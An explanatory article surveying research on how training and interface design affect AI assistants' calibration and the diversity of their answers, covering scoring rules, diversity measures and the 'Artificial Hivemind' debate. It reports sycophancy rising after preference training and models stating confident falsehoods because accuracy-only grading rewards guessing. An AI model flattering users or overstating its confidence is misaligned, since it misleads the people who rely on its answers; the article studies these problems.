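# How the design of AI systems affects the calibration and diversity of beliefs

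## What calibration and diversity of belief are, and where design affects them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. People use assistants to answer questions, explain ideas, teach and draft arguments. Someone who learns about the world this way picks up facts, a degree of confidence in each claim, and an impression of what other answers exist. Researchers study the confidence under the name "calibration" and the range of answers as "epistemic diversity" ("epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge"). Developers affect both when they choose training data, rewards and screen layouts, often as a side effect of trying to make the assistant more helpful.

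### Calibration

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when they gave an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Judging this takes many days, because a single dry day doesn't show that an 80% forecast was wrong. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 real forecasts by their stated chance of rain. It rained on 7 of the 31 occasions (23%) when the stated chance was between 20 and 29%, and on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when it was between 40 and 49%. The second figure looks too high, but calibration is hard to judge from so few forecasts, since one fewer wet day would have lowered the figure to 47%.

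The same definition carries over to a language model. Of the claims to which it attaches 70% confidence, about 70% should be true.

A forecaster can be calibrated and know very little. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Among language models too, the most accurate is not always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared fifteen models using the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% of the questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of any model, 0.103. A human tester who got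 only 70.5% right scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who picks at random among four options and reports 25% confidence every time.

People act on their own confidence in an answer, which can differ from the model's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, call this difference the calibration gap. In their hypothetical example, a model gives its chosen answer, C, a probability of 0.46 and then writes an explanation. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the right answer is A. In their experiments, which used models now long out of date, people did overestimate how often the answers were right, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the added length did not improve accuracy. A developer can therefore calibrate the model and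 leave the user as overconfident as before. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how language models express doubt, also complains that the model's uncertainty stays in probabilities that users never see.

### Epistemic diversity

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and reasoning strategies that a model can produce for a given question. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but when the researchers asked leading models for a proof ten times, they got Euclid's every time. When they asked a hundred times for a piece about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. These answers were all valid, but they were a small share of those the models could have given.

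Variety can exist within one answer, across one model's answers, or across a population of people and the systems they consult, and a design can do well at one level and badly at another. If an assistant gives every student the same balanced survey of three explanations for the fall of Rome, each student sees some variety, but the class never sees a fourth explanation. Dhingra (2026) reports in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that current models tend to include several perspectives in one answer, while their answers vary less from one occasion to the next.

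For a population, the number of different systems also matters, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) treats diversity as a property of a whole ecosystem of models. Kirsten and colleagues found that different models favour different answers, so a public is better served by several models than by one. The benefit is limited, however, because all the models they tested together named only 2 to 24% of the people on the reference lists, depending on the profession. The long-run fear is knowledge collapse, a lasting narrowing of the knowledge people can reach because they get it through a few similar systems. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that the variety of claims across 27 systems rose substantially over three years, but that every system still offered less variety than a plain web search.

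Variety in a model's answers is useful only when the answers are defensible and differ in substance. Naming a different wrong capital each time doesn't help, and neither does rewording the same claim. Kirsten and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of a set of valid answers that the model's outputs include. Checking validity matters in practice because a model pushed to vary its answers may start making things up. When the researchers kept asking for new names and ruled out those already given, 22% of the rounds added no new valid name, and for one older model, Qwen 2.5, invalid names accounted for 71%.

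A model's answers can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separated this loss of variety from the loss among correct answers. The loss among correct answers was only 38% of the total on one set of programming problems, but 83.4% on a test of following instructions.

### Why a group gains from variety

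Ask several people to estimate a number and take the average of their guesses. An exact identity connects the group's error to the errors of its members, if error means the squared distance from the truth:

error of the average = average error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the true value is 50 and the guesses are 40, 60 and 70. The individual squared errors are 100, 100 and 400, which average 200. The mean guess is 56.7, and its squared error is 44.4. The difference, 155.6, is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. The identity holds because each person's error is the signed distance from the truth to the group's mean plus the signed distance from that mean to the guess. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the signed distances of the guesses from their mean add up to zero.

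The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem and uses it as part of a general case for diversity in groups. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) proves it for a whole family of distance measures, not just squared distance. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar diversity term for many kinds of combined machine prediction.

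If the three people instead ask the same assistant and repeat its answer, 60, nobody is further from the truth than before, and the person who would have said 70 is closer. The individuals' average squared error falls from 200 to 100. But the variance falls to zero, so the squared error of the group's average rises from 44.4 to 100.

If the members of a crowd all ask the same assistant, adding more of them does not remove the errors they share. In Page's formula for the expected error of a crowd, the part due to independent scatter shrinks as the crowd grows, but the square of the members' shared bias stays the same size. Averaging does not remove correlated errors either.

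### How the two aims fit together

Suppose the evidence supports three explanations, with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5%. An assistant that always gives the first and says it is 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but if it has a million users, they will all hear the same explanation. An assistant that picks an explanation at random in those proportions will spread all three through the population, but each user will hear only one, and about 300,000 will hear one that is probably false. If the assistant instead gives all three with their probabilities, every user gets both the right confidence and the alternatives. This keeps minority answers in proportion to the evidence for them. If new evidence raises the probability of the first explanation to 99.9%, the others nearly disappear from the answer, as they should.

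Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, build a general framework that treats a confident falsehood and a run of near-identical stories as two forms of miscalibration. For each, they compare the distribution a model produces with the one it should match. They discuss the objection that these failures have different causes and need different repairs, grant that no single repair will fix both, and offer the framework as a means of diagnosis. It works for diagnosis up to a point. Facts determine the target distribution for rain or the date of a battle, but a prompt like "write about a famous physicist" has no correct answer, so somebody has to decide whether the model should match Wikipedia's list, the physics curriculum or what readers enjoy.

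Learning that well-informed people disagree about a claim is itself a reason to be less confident in it. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how much to trust one's own judgement. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) lists it as one of four reasons to preserve disagreement when building AI systems. An assistant that leaves out an unresolved dispute deprives its users of the other views and leaves them more confident than they should be.

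### Diversity as a standard of its own

The basic argument for treating diversity separately from accuracy is that accuracy tests cannot detect a lack of diversity. If a thousand answers all give Euclid's proof, a marker will give each one full marks, and nobody could tell from the marks that the answers were the same.

Kirsten and colleagues draw on several traditions to explain why the missing variety would be useful. Helen Longino argued that a community whose members hold different assumptions can correct distortions that none of them could detect alone. Kevin Zollman argued that communities that agree too early may settle on the worse theory. Standpoint theorists hold that what people are in a position to know depends partly on their social situation. Fazelpour and Fleisher apply this idea to the labelling of hate speech, where a majority vote can discard the judgement of the few annotators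 best able to recognise it. They add that recruiting more people from the same demographic group does not solve the problem by itself, because the relevant expertise comes from reflection and shared work as well as from belonging to the group.

Most of these arguments defend diversity as a means to truth. Someone who cares only about accuracy could accept them all, as long as they care about what a community will believe in twenty years as well as what it believes today. The argument from understanding differs because it appeals to a benefit that accuracy seems to leave out, even in the long run. A student who has seen several proofs of a theorem has no more true conclusions than after seeing one, but understands better why the theorem holds and has more methods to try on the next problem.

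But more diverse views can mean more error. If the guess of 70 in the earlier example were 100, the variance would quadruple, from 155.6 to 622.2, but the average error would rise even more, from 200 to 900. The error of the group's average would therefore rise from 44.4 to 277.8. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* notes, the more diverse of two groups is sure to do better only when their average errors are equal.

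Most defenders of diversity accept this objection and narrow their claim. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority position deserves preserving. They favour a balanced presentation where rival views are equally justified, and a proportionate one where a consensus is justified, since balance would then make outlying views seem better supported than they are. Dhingra shows that one question can call for both approaches. An assistant asked how to manage severe chronic pain should give the same facts about doses and drug interactions every time, but offer a wide choice of treatments. The objection still applies where people disagree about which answers are valid. Kirsten and colleagues assume that an outside judge can settle validity, and much depends on that assumption when a question is contested.

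### Where design comes in

Developers build an assistant in stages, and at each stage they make a choice about knowledge, even if they don't see it that way. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example.

A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using nearly six trillion fragments for this stage. The developer chooses the texts and their proportions. The resulting base model is often well calibrated, because the best way to predict text is to give each continuation its true probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models of many sizes and found that nearly all were calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answered directly. It also found that later training or step-by-step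 reasoning could break this calibration.

For the larger Olmo 3 model, all training after text prediction took about 9 of 56 days. This later training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses from sources the developers choose. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering imitated responses from two other models. Karouzos and colleagues found that it lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning at this stage. A sister version trained on examples from more sources had only 38% less variety than the base model, but it began as a copy of the first version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources.

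Preference training then moves the model towards whichever of two responses a rater prefers. The developer decides what makes a response preferable, such as a confident tone, a careful one or agreement with the user. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, the developer used no rater and simply ranked a large model's response above a small model's. Even so, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophancy, or siding with the user without evidence that warrants it, more than doubled at this stage.

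Correctness-reward training gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, a wild guess never scores lower than "I don't know", so the developer has to decide whether to reward the model for admitting uncertainty. Hu and colleagues list such all-or-nothing rewards among the causes of overconfidence.

The remaining design choices don't change the model itself. Developers write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and can use them to request one recommendation or several. They may also add retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to answer from, so the selection of documents limits what it can report. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval increased the variety of claims, and did so more for topics about the United States than for topics about some other countries. Finally, the usual chat interface shows only one of the many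 answers the model could have given, and its designers decide whether to indicate that other answers were possible or that the model was uncertain.

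## Measuring calibration and diversity

To tell whether a new reward or screen layout has made an assistant more overconfident, or its answers more alike, a developer needs measurements from before the change. To measure calibration, the developer asks the assistant many questions with known answers and records how confident it was in each answer and whether it was right. To measure diversity, the developer asks about one subject many times and compares the answers.

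### Scoring confidence

For N answers, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that says 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports p. The model scores (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

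q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability p affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 100% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

Not every plausible score has this property. If the developer drops the square and uses the plain distance between confidence and outcome, then at q = 0.7 an honest report of 70% has an expected score of 0.42, while a claim of 100% has 0.30. A model does best under this score by claiming certainty about everything it thinks more likely than not. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is proper, but its penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, while the Brier penalty stops at 1. The choice of score matters even more when developers use it as a training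 reward, since the model then learns to give whatever kind of report scores best.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the developer sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, for example 60–70% and 70–80%, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. An ECE of 0.08 means that confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. But a model can have a low ECE and still be no more useful than the forecaster who says 50% every day.

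Suppose two models answer the same questions and each gets 70% right. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% on half the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 50% on the rest, where it is right half the time. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17. The second model's score is lower, and therefore better, because its confidence separates the easier questions from the harder ones. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the gap between its accuracy on each half and its overall accuracy of 0.7.

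Now suppose the easy half is about geography and the hard half is about drug doses. The model that always gives 70% confidence is underconfident by 20 points on geography and overconfident by 20 points on drug doses. These errors cancel in the overall ECE because all its answers fall into one group. If the developer computes ECE separately for each subject, both values are 0.2. Someone who uses the assistant only for medical questions needs the drug-dose figure, because the overall ECE of zero would mislead them.

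ECE also makes a well-calibrated model look worse than it is when the test is small. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of ten answers, its accuracy on them will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, just by chance. With a thousand answers, the average difference is about one point. ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction, so they don't cancel out. Narrower confidence groups make this worse because each holds fewer answers. On a test of 100 questions, the model that always gives 70% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.037 and the more informative model about 0.045, so the less useful model would tend to get the better score.

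The Brier score also has a weakness, because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that gets 95% of an easy test right and states 95% confidence in every answer scores 0.0475, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer therefore needs accuracy, the Brier score and ECE together, along with the Brier score of a baseline that states the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the baseline scores 0.21. If the model's own Brier score is higher, its varying confidence is less informative by this measure than stating 70% every time.

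### Counting different claims

Diversity can't be checked against outcomes, so the developer has to decide what counts as a different answer. Wright and colleagues counted claims when they compared language models with web search. They chose 155 topics covering 12 countries and general subjects, including nuclear weapons, marriage, K-pop and the Falklands War. For each topic they used 200 prompts modelled on questions from real users. They varied the wording because different people ask in different ways, and they wanted to know what a population would hear. They collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models, which answered both from memory and with retrieved documents.

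A language model then split the answers into about 70 million short claims that make sense on their own. For instance, it might split "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 after weeks of protest" into one claim about the date and another about the protests. The researchers instructed it to stay faithful to the text and skip remarks about the answer itself. Human annotators checked samples for distorted and missing claims. The researchers compared an automated judge with those annotators, then used the judge to choose among three versions of the instructions.

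The next task was to group claims that mean the same thing. A common shortcut uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. But two sentences can score high on this measure and still contradict each other. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not. Replacing "information theory" with "quantum theory" still left a similarity of about 0.8.

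They therefore put two claims in the same group only if each implied the other. Testing every pair would have taken too long, so a program found the six most similar earlier claims for each new one, and a second model tested only those. In a trial on 50,000 claims, 98.4% of the matches the second model found among the ten most similar claims were in the first six. Even so, the study needed about 744 million tests.

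When the automated judge checked claims that this strict rule had left outside a group, it found that 13.8% belonged in it. Grouping by similarity alone left out only 0.4%, but the claims in each group had less in common, and the groups scored 3.48 out of 5 for cohesion instead of 4.17. Strict grouping tends to raise the count for every system, so comparisons between systems are more reliable than the totals.

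With the groups in place, the researchers computed Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure they took from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a habitat:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic, with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The common claim contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 to the sum, and each rare one contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230. The total is 0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6. The model's output is as varied as 2.6 claims made equally often.

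If all four claims were equally common, D would be 4. If the main claim grew to 97% and the others shrank to 1% each, D would fall to 1.2, although there would still be four claims. Combining two equally large sets of claims that have the same D and nothing in common doubles D, so a system with twice the D of another offers twice the variety.

A system that produces more text has more chances to make a rare claim, just as a naturalist who catches more insects will usually find more species. Ecologists correct for this by estimating coverage, the share of all individuals in a habitat that belong to species already in the sample. If 200 claims in a sample of 1,000 occur only once, the next claim has roughly a 20% chance of being new, so coverage is about 80%. To compare systems fairly, Wright and colleagues cut the larger samples down until their coverage matched that of the least complete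 one. Cutting every sample to the same number of claims would have been less fair, because a thousand claims might include everything a repetitive system would say but only a small part of what a varied one would.

### What Wright and colleagues found

Variety rose over time in every model family except Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation. GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic, but web search reached 3,110. The search figure was based on only the top 40 Google results, at most, for the bare name of each topic. Because of the adjustment for coverage, the true gap is at least as large as the reported one.

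Search is thus at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 15.7% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news release about the study, incorrectly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied.

In a statistical model that allows for differences between the systems, the estimated average was about 940 effective claims when the systems answered from memory and about 656 higher when they had documents to work from. The increase was larger for countries where the documents were more varied.

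Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Small models averaged about 1,130 effective claims, medium-sized models about 910 and large models about 720. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material whenever a topic comes up. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5, the most varied model in the study, so nobody outside the company can say whether it fits this pattern.

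The researchers also asked whose knowledge the claims reflected. For eight countries, they matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the eight, the claims found in English Wikipedia were significantly more varied than those found in the local one, and the reverse was not true for any country. The prompts were in English, so the result applies to people who ask in English. Someone who asks about a Brazilian politician, for example, is more likely to get claims found in English-language sources than claims Brazilians have written.

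Hill–Shannon diversity does not depend on whether the claims are true. If the model in the worked example made its main claim 60% of the time instead of 70%, and an invented claim the other 10%, D would rise from 2.6 to 3.4. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be interpreted alongside factuality, but their comparison does not combine the two. The measure also gives a minor date the same weight as a rival explanation. With thousands of effective claims per topic, much of the variety is probably in details, so the results don't show whether a reader would see more than one account of why the Berlin Wall fell.

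The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025, and it includes no version of Claude or Gemini, so the figures don't directly measure the assistants people use at the end of 2026. The researchers chose many of the topics by hand, partly from an outsider's point of view, and left out obscure ones with poor Wikipedia articles. The comparison with search concerns what people find as a group, but someone who opens one web page may well learn less than someone who reads one chatbot answer.

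### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

When Wright and colleagues instead used average embedding similarity to measure the answers they had collected, the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, and so did most of the rise over time. Yet the best-known evidence that models all say similar things relies on this same measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied how similarly a large set of models answered a sample of them. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference (University of Washington, 2026).

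Jiang and colleagues reported that a model repeats itself when asked the same thing again, and that different models give strikingly similar answers. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and described the 1,250 answers as forming "just two primary clusters", one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. They also counted how many models produced the 50 most similar answers to each request. The average was about eight, whereas it would have been one if every model had its own way of answering.

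In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalyzed 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, which Jiang's team had shared with them, and collected 750 more from 15 mostly newer models. They used a language model to label nearly all the answers by what they compared time to.

The river appeared in 90.2% of the original team's answers and 80.5% of the new ones. The weaver, supposedly the centre of the second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% and 13.6%. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, such as a thief, a sculptor and a glacier. Three automatic clustering methods also found more than two groups at nearly every setting. The two-dimensional plot that had suggested two clusters is unreliable because such a plot captures only about 18% of the variation in the 43 models' answers.

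Correcting the number of clusters does not make the models look more original. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an effective number of metaphors with the same formula as Hill–Shannon diversity and got 6.2 for the new answers. But 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, and these came from only five of the models. Among the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, the river was the most common, and the effective number was 1.9, below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

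Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. The reanalysis covered twelve topics, and by one count the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but 23% of those about nature.

The main disagreement is about how similar two answers must be for the similarity to mean anything. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, such as introducing an invented religion and describing what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.11 for these unrelated pairs. Any two answers on the same subject will be far more similar than that, whoever writes them, because they share a topic, vocabulary and rough format.

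Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text. The typical similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence, yet between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded it. In general, similarity was a weak guide to whether answers shared an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a pair that doesn't only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

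Some of the effect survived this stricter comparison. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Part of the remaining difference may be due to style, because the original pairs each came from a single model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of 43. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the published evidence doesn't establish that the hivemind is real, but that they haven't disproved it either.

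The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the models were fully interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. The observed count is well below 22 but also well above one, and nobody has worked out what count 25 truly varied sources would produce.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training, but they tested only one alternative, a different way of sampling the model's words. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request alone could raise the measured variety. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation, and that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple.

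### Comparing models with people

The most important missing comparison was with human writers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. If so, the models would be reproducing a human habit, and using them would not make writers' metaphors less diverse.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues made such a comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026). They gave 23 models 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from a collection in which volunteers had written answers. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, so their figures can be compared with those of the reanalysis, though the prompts were different.

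| Two answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| To the same prompt, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| To the same prompt, from different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| To the same prompt, from different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| To the same prompt, from the same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

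Compared with 0.11, even the human answers look nearly identical, at 0.66. The models' answers still look more alike than the human ones, but by a much smaller margin than when compared with 0.11. The most like-for-like comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.09. Comparing one model with several people is less balanced and gives a gap of 0.20, but Davey and colleagues argue that it matches how people live, because they hear from many other people but consult the same assistant.

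The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but this does not explain the result. The difference within models remained when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters and compared letter sequences instead of embeddings. The exception was Basque, where different people gave more similar answers than different models did.

There were only about three human answers per prompt. Variety can also come from poor answers as well as from different ideas. Some of the smallest models looked varied in Japanese and Basque because they wrote incoherent text, and careless answers from volunteers could raise the human figure for variety in the same way.

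Other comparisons strengthen the original hivemind study's evidence that models' answers vary somewhat less than people's, but the size of the gap depends on the task and the measure. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgements, reports that Wenger and Kenett found models resembled one another more than people did on standard creativity tests, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) avoids the problems of embeddings by asking for ratings from 1 to 6 and computing the effective number of ratings used. People generally spread their ratings more widely than models did, though two models matched or exceeded the human spread on friendly feelings when answering as people from Mexico or Chile.

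### Choosing the measure and the baseline

A developer also needs to know whether a similarity score agrees with what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how similar the answers in 90 pairs were in meaning and, separately, in form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the judgements of meaning. The correlation rose to 0.61 when the researchers used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the judgements of form, which covers features such as lists, headings and length, and this correlation was not statistically significant.

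Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures. To put the measures on a common scale, they asked how close the distance between models is to the distance between repeated answers from one model:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance comes from pairs of answers drawn across all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models differ no more than repeated answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, the random, between-model and within-model distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, which gives N = 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. For BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, N was only 0.34. The models look almost interchangeable by embeddings but quite distinct by BLEU because they make similar points in different words.

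This also helps explain why two studies appear to conflict on whether models' answers are becoming more varied. Wright and colleagues found that models' claims became more varied over time, while Qiu and colleagues found that, among models released between 2024 and 2026, newer ones were more repetitive. In the second study, repeated answers from one model changed significantly on 22 measures and became more similar on 17 of them. Answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and became more different on 14. The studies tested different models, but Wright and colleagues also changed the wording of the question 200 times, while Qiu and colleagues repeated it exactly. A newer model could well make more varied claims than an older one when the wording changes and still give more similar answers when the same question is repeated.

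Judging the quality of unusual answers is also difficult. Using another model as the judge is cheap, but Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that automated judges agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Preserving several answers matters most in these cases.

The right baseline depends on the decision the measurement will inform. To find out whether a training stage narrowed a model's answers, a developer should compare its answers with those of the version from before that stage, using the same prompts. To find out whether people lose variety by switching from search engines to assistants, researchers should compare assistants with web search, as Wright and colleagues did. To support a claim that assistants will make human writing more uniform, researchers need a sample of human writing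 with enough answers per prompt to show how often people also give the obvious answer. Such samples are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

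## Training a model to report when it may be wrong

Developers compare versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods as fact. If a model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, a random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing has the higher expected score. The same is true of any question where a guess might be right. Correctness-reward training uses the same scoring rule, so it also gives the model an incentive to guess.

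### Why guessing pays

Part of the problem comes from the first stage of training, when a base model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the share of such facts that a calibrated base model gets wrong is at least the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors. This is because the number of facts that appeared once indicates how many never appeared. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text repeats them many times.

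A base model can therefore be calibrated and still make things up. It gives many dates a small probability each, then writes one of them with no sign of doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this research, points out that a model can avoid such errors by declining to answer. Later training could teach models to do so, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses out of ten. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4) than an answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

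In a later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once in the ordinary way and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
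| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten of those guesses were right.

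### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary grading, and setting it to 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 points.

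Some human exams, including India's JEE, already penalise wrong answers, as do earlier tests of hallucination. The new proposal is to state the scoring rule in each question and use it in mainstream tests. When the rule is hidden, the model has to guess how much an error matters, and no single balance between answering and abstaining suits every case. Stating the rule lets one model do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above that threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A developer can check for this by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at several thresholds, without asking it for a percentage.

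To see how grading affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71 to 61% for Gemini. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers.)

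In the same experiment, the four models were also told the penalty but tested without the safeguard. They usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" to every question.

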